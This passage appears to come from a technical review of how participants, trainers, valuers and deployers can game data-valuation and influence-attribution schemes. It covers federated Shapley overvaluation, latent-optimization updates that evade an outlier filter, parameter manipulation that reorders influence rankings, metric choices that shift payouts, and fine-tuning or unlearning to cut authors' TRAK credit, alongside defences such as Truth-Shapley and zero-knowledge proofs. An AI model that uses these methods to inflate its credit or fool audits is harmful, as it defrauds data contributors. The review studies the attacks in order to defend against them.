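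Under the Shapley value, the total is fixed, so a payment proportional to value should rise by the same percentage as the value. The payments Zheng and colleagues report don't match this for the attacker who knows the subsets. They print the same table for the informed and uninformed attackers, and its numbers fit the uninformed one. The changes in value are therefore better evidence of what an informed attacker would gain. All the experiments had only three clients, so they are weak evidence about a consortium of fifty.

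### How Truth-Shapley removes the incentive

Truth-Shapley, the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose, first calculates Shapley values with whole clients as the participants, each contributing either its full dataset or nothing. A client's total therefore never depends on a model trained on only part of that client's data. A second Shapley calculation then divides each client's total among its data blocks.

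With two clients, Ann's total is

$$\tfrac12 V(\text{Ann}) + \tfrac12\bigl[V(\text{both}) - V(\text{Ben})\bigr] = \tfrac12(0.6) + \tfrac12(0.9-0.3) = 0.6$$

A participant can influence only the retraining run on her own data, and she gains if the resulting model does well. She is already using all her data there, so she can't improve the model, and spoiling it would cost her money. She could still misreport during the second calculation, but this would only move value from one of her blocks to another.

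Zheng and colleagues proved that honest reporting maximises a client's expected value and minimises the other clients' expected total value, given the client's beliefs about what the others will report. The proof assumes that clients believe their full, honest dataset is the best they could use in retraining. The justification is that a self-interested client with better data would have used it in the real model, where it would earn more.

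That argument is weaker when a participant has a reason to keep its better data out of the real model. A hospital might be willing to use sensitive records in a model the server is about to discard, but not in one the consortium will release. A company might have a dataset whose licence forbids commercial use. If Ann used such data to raise the worth of her solo model from 0.6 to 0.8, her total would rise from 0.6 to 0.7 and Ben's would fall, but the real model would be no better. Zheng and colleagues separately note that the assumption excludes clients who also want to poison the real model.

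In the experiments, Truth-Shapley reduced the attacker's gain to exactly zero on every task. This result was inevitable because the attack improves retrained models by using the client's full dataset, which Truth-Shapley already requires. An attacker with outside data would have been a harder test.

When everyone is honest, Truth-Shapley performs almost as well as ordinary Shapley values. Models trained on the blocks it ranked highest averaged 63.8, against 63.7 for models trained on the blocks ranked highest by ordinary Shapley values. When the server instead used every block with an above-average score, Truth-Shapley did slightly worse, at 66.1 against 67.5. It also requires training fewer models. For the bank task, with 11 blocks spread over three clients, the ordinary calculation involves 2,048 subsets, while Truth-Shapley needs on the order of a hundred.

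Truth-Shapley depends on knowing who the clients are. If Ann registers each block under a separate name, the server treats each block as a client's full dataset and again asks for a model trained on only one of them. She can then train on both, as in the original attack, and raise her combined value to 0.8. Lee and colleagues' remedy for splitting, which pays each provider the sum of the values of their examples, doesn't help because that sum depends on retraining with parts of a client's data. A consortium of known hospitals can check identities and use Truth-Shapley, but an open platform would have to prevent both splitting and training on data the server didn't ask for.

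Another approach measures the value of data using a validation set that the participants never see. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* combines such a measure with semivalues. This guarantees that honesty is a participant's best choice if the others are honest too, but only for Bayesian models, which represent uncertainty about their parameters as probabilities.

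### Shaping the updates themselves

A server can avoid retraining by reusing the updates that clients send during training. For each round, it combines the updates of different groups of clients and measures how well the resulting models perform. The federated Shapley value, or FedSV, averages each client's contribution within a round and adds up the results over all rounds. Because there is no separate retraining phase, an attacker has to manipulate the same updates that train the real model.

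Pejo and colleagues describe a client who cheats as rational, weighing the quality of the shared model against its own score and the scores of others. They designed one attack to raise the client's score and another to lower a chosen rival's, and both worked in a range of settings. An earlier attack, ACE, targeted a simpler score that rewards clients whose updates resemble the combined update. The attacker predicts the next global model and submits something similar, without needing good data.

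Gao and colleagues assume a client with few or no examples of certain classes, such as a hospital with no scans of a particular disease. Its updates do little to help the model recognise that disease, so its score is low. The attacker makes up for the missing data with synthetic images from a decoder, a pre-trained network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into images. Each round, it adjusts the latent vector, generates a small batch of images labelled with the missing classes, and trains on these together with its real data. It keeps the latent vector as the starting point for the next round.

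The adjustment minimises the sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \bigl[1-\cos\theta(z)\bigr] + \Bigl|\,\lVert g(z)\rVert - \lVert g^{\dagger}\rVert\,\Bigr| + \text{CE}(z)$$

Here $z$ is the latent vector, $g(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the synthetic images, and $g^\dagger$ is a reference update that represents honest training. The first term is small when $\theta$, the angle between $g(z)$ and $g^\dagger$, is small. The second is small when $g(z)$ and $g^\dagger$ have the same size, which makes the update harder to spot. The third is the ordinary classification loss, which keeps the images recognisable to the model as members of their classes, though they don't have to look realistic to people.

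If the reference is the latest change in the global model, as Gao and colleagues suggest, the first term as written has the wrong sign. A gradient points towards higher loss, but training lowers the loss, so the attacker should align the negative gradient with that change. This is probably a slip in notation, since the attack would otherwise work against the training it is supposed to assist.

The attack must also keep the final model's accuracy within a small tolerance of the honest result. Each update must stay below a maximum size, within a set distance of honest updates, and within the communication budget. If an update is too far from the honest ones, the attacker projects it back towards them or sends an honest update instead.

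### How much credit the attacker gained

The main experiments used FedSV with ten clients, each holding about 3,000 images from only some of the classes. Gao and colleagues first ran an honest version, then made its lowest-ranked client the attacker. The table gives that client's share of the total score when it was honest, when it injected random noise, and when it used the latent optimization attack. The last two columns give its rank and the change in the global model's accuracy under the attack, compared with the honest run.

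| Images and network | Honest | Noise | Attack | Rank | Accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.055 | 0.007 | 0.168 | 2 | +0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.076 | 6 | +7.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.116 | 4 | −1.9 |
| FashionMNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.000 | 0.027 | 0.074 | 6 | −0.9 |
| FashionMNIST, WRN-28-10 | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.089 | 7 | −4.4 |
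| FashionMNIST, VGG-16 | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.107 | 5 | −3.6 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.093 | 6 | −2.9 |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 0.000 | 0.034 | 0.095 | 7 | +2.1 |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 0.000 | 0.030 | 0.126 | 6 | −2.4 |

With ten clients, an equal share would be 0.1, so the attack typically raised the client with the smallest share to an average share. The attacker moved into the upper half of the ranking in only three of the nine settings, although Gao and colleagues describe it as doing so in general.

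The zeros in the "honest" column make the gains look larger than they are. Before calculating shares, Gao and colleagues subtract the lowest client's score from everyone's, so that client gets zero whatever it contributed. The 0.055 in the first row doesn't fit this rule, and they don't explain it. They also chose the client that came last in one run, so its share would probably rise by chance in a second run. Even random noise raised it in seven of the nine settings. The attack beat noise in all nine, usually by a wide margin, which is better evidence that it works than the gains over the "honest" column.

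Clients that already ranked highly had less to gain. In one comparison, a client rose from second place to first. In another test, high-ranking attackers stayed close to their honest scores or fell slightly. The attacker's share rose steadily as it used more synthetic data. The attack also worked with 7, 12 and 15 clients. It worked with leave-one-out scores too, though this was reported only for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

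Gao and colleagues also adapted the Shadow and Outlier attacks, which Wang and colleagues designed for sellers who hand over their data. For a client that started last, Shadow gave a share of 0.113 and Outlier gave 0.080, compared with 0.155 for latent optimization. FedSV scores a client's whole update by how much it improves the model, so a few unusual examples with large gradients are less useful to the attacker than under top-k payment.

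The only defence tested was a filter that discards updates far from the majority. It flagged the attacker in between 0 and 2% of rounds, while picking one of the ten clients at random would do so in 10%. The filter therefore removed honest clients more readily than the attacker, probably because honest clients with unusual data send unusual updates.

Pejo and colleagues found that aggregation rules designed to resist malicious clients can substantially change contribution scores even when every client is honest. One such rule, Krum, uses only the update closest to its neighbours.

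### Whether the attacker sees other clients' updates

In the threat model that Gao and colleagues define, the attacker cannot see other clients' updates. It builds the reference $g^\dagger$ from the difference between the last two global models, $w_t - w_{t-1}$, which every client can see. The description of the full algorithm contradicts this, because the reference there is the median of the honest clients' updates for the current round. The attacker also measures how far its own update is from those updates and projects it back if the distance is too large.

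A client that follows the stated threat model could do none of this. It never sees the other clients' individual updates, and in a normal round those clients may not have finished training when it needs their updates. To get them, it would have to collude with someone at the server or with other clients, who would have to send their updates early, but the paper studies a single attacker.

The experimental section doesn't make clear which reference the researchers used. The choice might not affect the gain in score much, because the change in the global model is an average of the clients' latest updates and should point in roughly the same direction as their median, at least when training is progressing smoothly.

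The detection results are more doubtful. The filter flags updates far from the majority, so an attacker who can measure that distance exactly and correct for it will pass. An attacker who sees only the global models would have to guess how much honest clients differ from one another. The near-zero detection rates therefore apply to a better-informed attacker than the one in the threat model. Testing the weaker attacker would require repeating the experiment with $w_t - w_{t-1}$ as the only reference and no access to honest updates for the distance check.

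The availability of a suitable decoder is another strong assumption. In the experiments, the decoder had been trained on the same kind of images as the task. Public models might provide such a decoder for photographs of animals and vehicles, but training one to generate convincing examples of a rare disease would require the data that the hospitals lack.

### Whether the attacker deserves the credit

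Credit from the overvaluation attack is undeserved, because it comes from models that the server throws away. But synthetic images can improve the real model. If a client generates useful examples of a missing class, a score that measures usefulness should go up.

In six of the nine settings, the global model was less accurate when the client attacked than when it was honest, yet the client's score rose. The clearest case is WRN-28-10 on FashionMNIST, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points and the client climbed from tenth place to seventh. Some of the smaller differences in accuracy could be due to chance, since the tables don't show how much results vary between runs. Still, nothing in these six cases suggests that the client earned its higher score.

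The same network gained 7.1 points in accuracy on CIFAR-10. If the client really caused that improvement, it made a large contribution, and its share of 0.076 would be modest. This gain also fits poorly with the threat model, which allows only a small change in accuracy in either direction. Gao and colleagues don't say how small, and they describe the accuracy as staying within a narrow margin.

Whether a client should be paid for useful synthetic data depends partly on what the clients agreed to pay for. If they agreed to pay for real patient records, which are expensive to collect, a client that submits generated ones has broken the contract even if the model improves. If they agreed to pay for improvement from any source, the client has a reasonable claim, but a weak one when the decoder is public, because the server could have generated the same images itself at little cost.

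A server could test this by adding images from the public decoder to its own training and then scoring the clients again. A client that contributed nothing beyond the decoder's output should lose its advantage, while one with real examples of a rare class should keep most of it. More broadly, *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes indices for judging whether the design of evaluations and audits encourages gaming or real improvement.

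A simpler attack in Gao and colleagues' experiments gives better evidence of undeserved credit. The client copies the reference direction, scales it to a normal size and submits it as its own update, without using synthetic images. This moved a client from last place to seventh, with a share of 0.105, whereas the full attack moved it to fourth, with a share of 0.163. The client received about an average share even though it added no information beyond what the other participants had already provided.

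## Trainers and valuers who change the scores

An insider can shift payments from one seller to another without changing any data. A trainer can release a model that performs about as well as an honestly trained one but produces different scores. A valuer can keep the honestly trained model and change the performance measure used for scoring. In both cases the product barely changes, so a buyer who only uses the model has little reason to suspect anything.

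### Who trains and who scores

In the threat model of Yadav and colleagues, the trainer submits altered parameters $\theta'$ whose test accuracy is similar to that of the honest $\theta^*$. The trainer might do this to help a seller by making their examples rank higher. This moves money between sellers, whereas a company that wants to owe authors less has to shrink their combined share.

In the paper Yadav and colleagues posted in September 2024, one party trains the model and a separate, honest party computes the scores. By October, they had given both jobs to a single "influence calculator", which trains dishonestly but still calculates the scores honestly. This arrangement resembles a platform that runs the whole process, but it makes the attack harder to explain, because such a platform could report false scores without altering the model.

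The work appeared at the AISTATS conference under a new title, *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2026). The models are logistic regressions, according to its abstract. The figures below come from the 2024 preprint.

### How a similar model can reverse a ranking

The earlier example of fitting one number to 0, 0, 0 and 4 shows why accuracy doesn't determine the scores. The honest fit is $\theta = 1$. Suppose the only test value is 2, and we give helpful examples positive scores. The Hessian is 1, so each example's score is the test gradient times the example's own gradient. The test gradient is $1-2=-1$, so the example 4 gets a score of $(-1)(-3)=3$ and each 0 gets $(-1)(1)=-1$.

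A trainer who submits $\theta = 3$ also misses the test value by 1, but from the other side. The test gradient is now 1, so the 4 scores $-1$ and each 0 scores 3. The two models have the same test error but produce opposite rankings of the training points.

With thousands of parameters, the trainer has to search for a suitable model. Let $S$ be the set of training examples that currently outrank the target. The attack minimises

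$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{z\in S}\mathcal{I}_{\theta'}(z, Z_{\text{test}})\;-\;\mathcal{I}_{\theta'}(z_{\text{target}}, Z_{\text{test}})$$

while keeping $\theta'$ within a distance $C$ of $\theta^*$. This raises the target's score and lowers the scores of the examples above it. Raising the target's score alone worked less well, probably because rivals' scores could rise at the same time. On CIFAR-10 it put 44% of targets in the top ten within a three-point accuracy drop, compared with 64% for the full attack.

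Each step of the search requires the gradient of a formula that already contains an inverse Hessian. For a linear model with 206,000 parameters, a direct calculation did not fit in the 12 GB of memory on a graphics card. The objective has the form $v_1^\top H^{-1} v_2$, where $v_1$ combines the test gradients and $v_2$ the training gradients. Yadav and colleagues first compute $u_1 = H^{-1}v_1$ and $u_2 = H^{-1}v_2$. They then hold both fixed and differentiate

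$$v_1^\top u_2 + u_1^\top v_2 - u_1^\top H u_2$$

This has the same value and slope as the original at the current parameters, but doesn't require differentiating an inverse. Memory use fell to 7 GB, and each step took about two minutes, so 100 steps would take a little over three hours. Anyone who trains models for a living easily has the resources to run the attack.

### How often the attack worked

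Yadav and colleagues used a pre-trained ResNet-50 network to turn each image into 2,048 numbers, then trained a linear classifier on those numbers. They used half of each test set to compute influence scores and the other half to measure accuracy. For each dataset they picked 50 training images at random, attacked them one at a time, and counted how many ranked first.

| Dataset | Training images | Honest accuracy | Success within a 3-point drop | Best success at any drop | Drop at best success |
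|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 89.8% | 64% | 90% | 5.7 points |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 3,680 | 92.2% | 88% | 94% | 5.4 points |
| Caltech-101 | 6,941 | 94.9% | 74% | 85% | 3.8 points |

For comparison, they also gave the target a very large weight during training. This never moved an image to first place, and it moved at most 10% of images into the top 300 within the three-point limit.

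With 50 targets per dataset, the success rates are imprecise. A measured rate of 64% is compatible with a true rate from about half to three quarters. Yadav and colleagues also tried several distances, two learning rates and five starting points, and reported the best results. That seems fair because this attacker has the training and test sets and can compute the scores before handing over the model.

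The accuracy limit allows a large increase in errors. On Caltech-101, a three-point drop raises the error rate from 5.1% to 8.1%, an increase of almost 60%. Anyone with the data could train an unmanipulated linear classifier with little compute and notice the difference. A smaller distance $C$ preserves more accuracy but lowers the success rate, so a trainer who faces a strict accuracy check would succeed less often than the rates in the table.

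The attack also depends on knowing the test set. When Yadav and colleagues recomputed the scores with the unseen half of the test images, the targets fell in the ranking. More of them stayed in the top $k$ when $k$ was large, because they could fall further without leaving it. A separate valuer could therefore defend against the attack by choosing the test points only after the trainer has submitted the model. The merged influence calculator would choose its own test points, so this defence would need an outsider to choose them instead.

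Images that started near the top or bottom of the ranking were much easier to raise than the others, because their scores changed most when the parameters changed. One of the most harmful examples can therefore be easier to lift to first place than an average one, which should worry anyone who uses influence scores to clean data.

A seller usually owns many examples, so Yadav and colleagues also attacked sets of targets. They define success as the fraction of the targets that reach the top $k$, but they can't have plotted this. With 100 targets and $k=1$, at most 1% of the targets could succeed, yet sets of 100 had the highest success rates for every $k$. The results make sense if success means the fraction of the top $k$ places that the targets occupy. This measure is also more useful, because it equals the seller's share of the compensation under top-$k$ payment. The success rate rose with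 the number of targets and fell as $k$ grew.

All these models are linear classifiers on top of a fixed network. Yadav and colleagues leave larger models to future work, and a search that needs gradients of influence scores would take far more compute for a language model.

### Examples that no model can raise

Even with a large distance $C$, some targets never reached the top. Yadav and colleagues proved that for logistic regression and any $k$, there is a training set, test set and target for which no parameters put the target in the top $k$.

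Their construction has one test point, an input $e$ with the label 1. One training example is identical to it, and another has the opposite input, $-e$, with the same label. Only one parameter matters for these three points. Whatever its current value, raising it lowers the loss on both copies of $e$ and raises the loss on $-e$. The two training examples therefore always have influences of opposite sign, and their relative ranking never changes. If the training set has $k$ copies of the higher-ranked example, the other can never enter the top $k$.

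The paper is inconsistent about the sign of the influence score, which determines which of the two examples ranks higher. The definition keeps the minus sign of the standard influence formula, so examples that increase the test loss score highest, and the example that matches the test point can't rank first. The algorithm in the appendix drops the minus sign and ranks helpful examples first, as a sensible payment rule would. The theorem holds either way if the two examples swap places.

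The theorem gives sellers little protection. It shows that unmovable examples can exist in an artificial dataset with a single test point, but it doesn't provide a way to find them in a real one. The attack failed on 10% of CIFAR-10 targets even with no limit on the accuracy drop, but the theorem doesn't show that those targets were impossible to raise. The search may have missed a suitable model, since trying more starting points increased the success rate.

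### Scaling a model to make a later one less fair

The second attack targets fairness reweighting and does not require searching for a particular ranking. In the version that Yadav and colleagues attack, the engineer uses influence scores from a base model to find the smallest change in the examples' weights that should close the gap between two groups without increasing the overall loss. The engineer then trains a second model on the reweighted data.

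The attacker trains the base model honestly, then multiplies all its parameters by a positive constant $\lambda$. A logistic regression predicts the positive class whenever $\theta^\top x$ is above zero. Multiplying by $\lambda$ doesn't change the sign of $\theta^\top x$, so the predicted classes and accuracy stay the same.

The probabilities do change, and influence scores depend on them. Suppose $\theta^\top x = 1$ for some person, which gives a probability of 73%. With $\lambda = 3$ this becomes 95%. The error term in the gradient then shrinks from 0.27 to 0.05 if the person's true label is positive, and grows from 0.73 to 0.95 if it is negative. The scaled model therefore shifts influence away from people it classifies correctly and towards people it gets wrong. The Hessian changes too, and the engineer ends up reweighting the data using misleading estimates.

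Yadav and colleagues tested the attack on three standard datasets on income, credit risk and rearrest. They measured the gap between two groups in how often the second model made a positive prediction. The attack increased this gap by up to 16%, presumably meaning percentage points, while the second model's accuracy stayed similar.

That figure is the maximum across the datasets and scaling constants, so the typical effect was smaller. The gap also didn't grow steadily with $\lambda$. An attacker would have to try several constants and simulate the rest of the process to find one that works.

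This attack passes the strictest possible accuracy check, but a reviewer could easily detect it by comparing the model's probabilities with the outcomes. If the honest model's probabilities were reliable, the scaled model would assign a probability of 95% in cases where it is right 73% of the time.

### Checking the reported scores

A valuer who simply makes up influence scores risks contradicting themselves. For a fixed model, the score of a training example on test point $t$ is a linear function of the test gradient $g_t$:

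$$\mathcal{I}(z_i, t) = g_t^\top c_i, \qquad c_i = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i)$$

The vector $c_i$ is the same for every test point, so an auditor who knows the model's $d$ parameters can test whether the scores are consistent. Yadav and colleagues describe this test, effectively a rank check, in an appendix. The auditor chooses $d$ test points whose gradients are linearly independent, asks for their scores, and solves for every $c_i$. The auditor then asks for scores on new test points and compares them with the scores these vectors predict.

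In the one-parameter example, with $\theta = 1$, the test values 2 and 5 have gradients of $-1$ and $-4$. Every training example's score on the second test value must therefore be four times its score on the first. The training value 4 should score 3 and 12, and each 0 should score $-1$ and $-4$. A valuer who reported 10 and 12 for a friend's example would fail this check.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that the check catches a valuer who returns arbitrary scores. It does if the valuer invents each score separately, but not if the valuer multiplies a friend's scores by the same factor on every test point. For example, if the valuer reports 30 and 120 instead of 3 and 12, the ratio is still four. Multiplying by ten replaces $c_i$ with $10c_i$, so the auditor's predictions still match. Detecting this requires the training example's own gradient, which an auditor without the training data doesn't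 have.

The check is also impractical for all but small models. To check a model with 206,000 parameters, an auditor needs more than 200,000 suitable test points before making the first comparison, and the whole Caltech-101 test set has 1,736 images. If a valuer publishes only a ranking, the auditor has nothing to check.

This weakens the case for the merged threat model. A party that both trains and scores could favour a friend by reporting false but consistent scores, and still submit the honestly trained model. Altering the model makes more sense when the trainer and valuer are separate, or when someone with the data can recompute the scores.

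*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) proposes a check for an auditor who has the data but can retrain the model only a limited number of times. It treats the scores as a linear prediction of how a model would behave if trained on any subset of the data. An auditor could retrain on random subsets and reject scores whose average squared error exceeds a limit. But a company could stay below that limit while halving every score and paying sellers half as much, or while slightly raising the scores of sellers it favours.

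The protocol instead estimates how much worse the reported scores predict than the best possible scores. With high probability, the auditor either rejects the scores or ends up with scores whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, even if the company cheats with unlimited computing power. Because the auditor compares the scores with fresh retrainings, it should also catch scores from an altered model if they predict badly enough. The number of retrainings grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ and does not depend on the size of the dataset.

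For payments, though, the tolerance $\varepsilon$ may have to be very small. If each random subset includes each example with probability one half, the extra error equals the sum of the squared changes to the scores. Suppose 100 sellers have one example each, and each example has a score of 0.005. Halving all the scores adds an error of $100 \times 0.0025^2 = 0.000625$. An auditor with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ could accept the halved scores and let the company keep half the money. To detect the change, the auditor would need a tolerance at least 16 times smaller, and so about 256 times as many retrainings. Spreading the same total score over more sellers would shrink the required tolerance further, so the auditor's work would grow with the dataset after all.

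An honest valuer could also fail this check. Karchmer and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions may be too inaccurate to come within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best scores.

### What an optimality check would establish

The influence formula assumes that the parameters minimise the training loss. An attacker's parameters generally don't, so Yadav and colleagues suggest checking whether the model is at least at a local minimum, where the average training gradient is zero. In the one-parameter example, the gradient is zero at $\theta=1$ but $(3+3+3-1)/4 = 2$ at $\theta=3$, so the check detects the altered model.

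For a bowl-shaped loss, a small gradient leaves an attacker little room. If the curvature is at least $m$ in every direction, then

$$\lVert\theta' - \theta^*\rVert \le \frac{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta')\rVert}{m}$$

The fairness experiments used regularised logistic regression, which meets this condition. An auditor with the training data could therefore rule out every model more than a small distance from the honest one. A model with scaled parameters would also fail this check, because the regularised loss has only one minimum.

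Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, let an auditor make a similar check without seeing the data. Their cryptographic proof bounds the distance between the trained model and the optimal one. The proof's size doesn't depend on the number of training steps, but the method applies only to problems with a bowl-shaped loss.

The check is much weaker for neural networks. Engineers usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero, so an auditor would have to accept a nonzero gradient. A network can also have many minima with similar accuracy but different influence scores. Panda and colleagues' experiment with two swapped images showed that even the order of the training data can matter. A trainer could run honest training with twenty random seeds and submit the model under which a friend's data ranks highest.

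### What a proof of training would establish

A zero-knowledge proof of training shows that a model came from running an agreed algorithm on a particular dataset, without revealing the model or the data. The trainer first commits to the dataset by publishing a cryptographic value that fixes its contents but hides them. *ZKBoost* (2026), which develops such a proof for a kind of decision-tree model, lists three requirements: an honest trainer can always produce a valid proof, anyone who produces one must know a dataset and a model that fit the claim, and the proof reveals only that the claim is true.

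Such a proof would stop the attacks of Yadav and colleagues, because neither the search for $\theta'$ nor the scaling step is part of the agreed algorithm. However, a trainer could still pick a favourable seed. Tan and colleagues note that a prover can bias a model through the seed while running the algorithm correctly, and they give this as a reason to verify the finished model instead of the training process. To prevent the trainer from choosing the seed, an outsider could supply it after the trainer has committed to the data and settings.

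A proof also doesn't show that the data is genuine. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes attackers who can forge or freely choose the committed dataset, and describes this exclusion as consistent with earlier work on proofs of training. Such a proof would not detect a seller's copied or altered images.

The main obstacle to proving the training of larger models is computing time. Training is long and often random, and the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls it substantially harder to prove than a single use of a finished model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system called Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, a modest image network, so a thousand steps would take more than ten days.

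Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by having the trainer prove the finished language model's loss instead. The trainer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses test passages, and the trainer proves the model's loss on them. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds. This is fast enough to use, but the proof certifies the model's performance and not how the trainer produced it, so an altered model that kept its accuracy could pass. Committing to the model first is still useful, because a trainer who doesn't know the test passages in advance can't tailor the model to them.

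Valuers can prove that they computed the scores correctly, too. In *ZK-Value*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) imagine a marketplace operator who divides $1 million among hospitals and quietly shifts 5% of it from a small rural hospital to a large client. The rural hospital sees only its own payment, and privacy rules stop the regulator from recomputing the scores. In their system, the hospitals and the buyer commit to their data, and the operator proves that the scores follow from that data and an agreed valuation function. Producing a proof took seconds to minutes in their tests, and checking it took less than 4.6 seconds.

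The speed comes from a valuation method that scores training examples by their similarity to the buyer's test examples and never trains the buyer's model. A trainer therefore has no parameters to alter, but the scores may not match what the data contributes to the model the buyer eventually builds. The survey also describes ZkAudit, a system that covers trained models. The provider proves that the model resulted from training on the committed data, and auditors can then request calculations on the data and the model, each with a proof that the result is correct. These calculations could in principle include influence scores.

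### Choosing the performance measure

None of these proofs shows that the agreed valuation function was a fair choice. A valuer who proposes the function can favour a friend without changing the data, the model or the arithmetic. Diehl and Wilson examined three choices that leave the trained model unchanged: which subsets are too small to count, how to scale the performance measure, and how to weigh different kinds of mistake. The first choice moved payouts on the credit dataset by several times the average.

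A valuer can shift money between data owners just by changing the scale of the error measure. Suppose a model's mean squared error is 100 with no data, 25 with Ann's data, 100 with Ben's and 1 with both. Ann's data reduces the error by 75 if she joins first and by 99 if she joins second, so her Shapley value is the average, 87. Ben's reduces it by 0 or 24, so his is 12. If the valuer uses the square root of the error instead, the four errors become 10, 5, 10 and 1, and the Shapley values become 7 and 2. Ben's share of a $10,000 payment split in proportion to these values rises from $1,212 to $2,222. Both measures are standard, and they always agree on which of two models is better.

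For classifiers, the valuer also has to decide how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case. Diehl and Wilson use a measure called net benefit:

$$\text{NB} = T - \frac{p}{1-p}\,F$$

Here $T$ is the true positive rate, $F$ is the false positive rate, and $p$ reflects the relative seriousness of the two errors. They varied $p$ only from 0.5 to 0.6, so the penalty on false positives ranged from 1 to 1.5. Few people could confidently say which penalty in that range is right for a medical test.

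The valuer can find the most favourable option with little extra work. Semivalues are linear in the performance measure, so a group's total value under net benefit changes linearly with the penalty. The best penalty for a friend is therefore at one end of the allowed range, and the valuer needs to compare only those two results. For the small-subset rule, a suitable Shapley estimate already contains the average contribution at each subset size, so the valuer can try every cutoff by recombining these averages, without training another model.

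Diehl and Wilson measure each swing as the difference between a person's best and worst outcomes, so the gain over a neutral setting would be smaller. The median person's swing of five average payouts also probably depends on negative values, because the average payout is 1 under every setting and most people can't be far above it at once. A market that couldn't charge sellers would have to treat negative values as zero, which would reduce the swings. Even so, a biased valuer could favour a whole group without some members' losses cancelling out the others' gains, as Diehl and Wilson found with random groups of a tenth of the data.

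Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, found the same problem with two of the most common measures, accuracy and the F1 score. Accuracy is the fraction of predictions that are correct. The F1 score combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. They ranked training examples by Shapley value under each measure and compared the rankings using Kendall correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation was 0.95 on a breast cancer dataset, but −0.19 on Titanic passenger records and −0.47 on credit data. At −0.47, switching measures reverses the order of almost three quarters of all pairs of examples.

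Very small training subsets may explain much of this. If 20% of borrowers default, a model that never predicts a default is 80% accurate but has an F1 score of 0. Models trained on a handful of examples often behave like that, and the Shapley value gives every subset size equal weight. The Banzhaf value puts most of its weight on subsets of about half the data, and its correlations were 0.94 on the Titanic records and 0.87 on the credit data. On a dataset called Pol, however, the correlation was lower for Banzhaf (0.40) than for Shapley (0.67). Diehl and Wilson also found that Banzhaf rankings were about as unstable as Shapley rankings when they changed the scale or the cost of errors.

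Leave-one-out gives the valuer fewer ways to change the scores. It doesn't use small subsets, so how the valuer treats them doesn't matter. Changing the scale can't alter the ranking, because every example is compared with the same full model. But the valuer could still choose between accuracy and F1, and leave-one-out pays nothing to two sellers with identical data.

A valuer acting in good faith can use the same search to show providers how much the results depend on the choice of performance measure. Tamine and colleagues offer a score that reflects how stable the ranking is as the measure changes. If the ranking is unstable, the providers could agree on several measures and be paid according to the average of the resulting values. Because semivalues are linear, this gives the same values as averaging the measures first. The providers would still have to agree on a scale for each measure,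 since a measure with larger numbers would dominate the average, and a biased valuer could try to influence that decision too.

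## Deployers who reduce what they owe

A company that owes authors a share of its revenue saves money whenever the valuer credits a free book instead of one of theirs. Keating and colleagues found that a company can cause this by training its finished model a little further, without altering any data or knowing how the valuer computes the scores. Their strongest attack cut the authors' share by 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra. It also made the model much worse at predicting the authors' writing, so a real company might gain less than one would expect from these figures.

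### What the company cannot do

The threat model has four parties: the authors, the company, the users who receive its text, and an independent valuer. The valuer has authentic copies of the books and of the model that generated the text. The company can't change, inspect or query the scoring method, and controls only how it trains the model before releasing it.

These restrictions favour the authors, so an attack that works under them should also work for a company that knows more.

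A company that used the authors' work less would rightly owe less, so Keating and colleagues count a fall in payments as an attack only if the company keeps the value of that work:

$$\min_{\theta'} P(\theta') \quad \text{such that} \quad V(\theta') \ge V(\theta) - \varepsilon$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the model's parameters before and after the extra training, $P$ is the payment to authors, and $V$ is the value the company gets from what the model learned from their books. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is how much of that value the company can lose and still count as having kept it. Keating and colleagues don't give $\varepsilon$ a number, so whether an attack succeeded depends on how much loss a reader accepts.

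### How further training moves the scores

The attack exploits the same bias towards outliers as the Outlier Attack, but the company changes the model instead of the examples. Fine-tuning on the authors' books makes the model fit them better, which shrinks their gradients. Unlearning the free books, which means training the model to do worse on them, enlarges their gradients.

The simpler attack only fine-tunes. The stronger one does both at once by minimising

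$$\mathbb{E}_{z\in D_A}\bigl[L(z;\theta')\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{z\in D_{\text{free}}}\bigl[L(z;\theta')\bigr]$$

where $D_A$ is the authors' books and $D_{\text{free}}$ is the free ones. Unlearning can make training unstable, so Keating and colleagues cap the size of its gradient at a constant $C$. A cap of zero leaves only fine-tuning.

Suppose the model gives the correct next character a probability of 0.7 in both a paid author's passage and a free one. Under TRAK, both scores contain the factor $1-0.7=0.3$. If fine-tuning raises the first probability to 0.9 and unlearning lowers the second to 0.4, the factors become 0.1 and 0.6. If nothing else changes, the free passage now scores six times as high as the author's and may replace it among the passages that earn payment.

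This also suggests why Yadav and colleagues failed to promote an image by giving it a large weight during training. The extra weight makes the model fit the image better, which shrinks the image's gradient. Keating and colleagues point out that their own attack succeeded by doing the opposite. But they don't report gradient sizes before and after the attack, so the evidence for their explanation is indirect.

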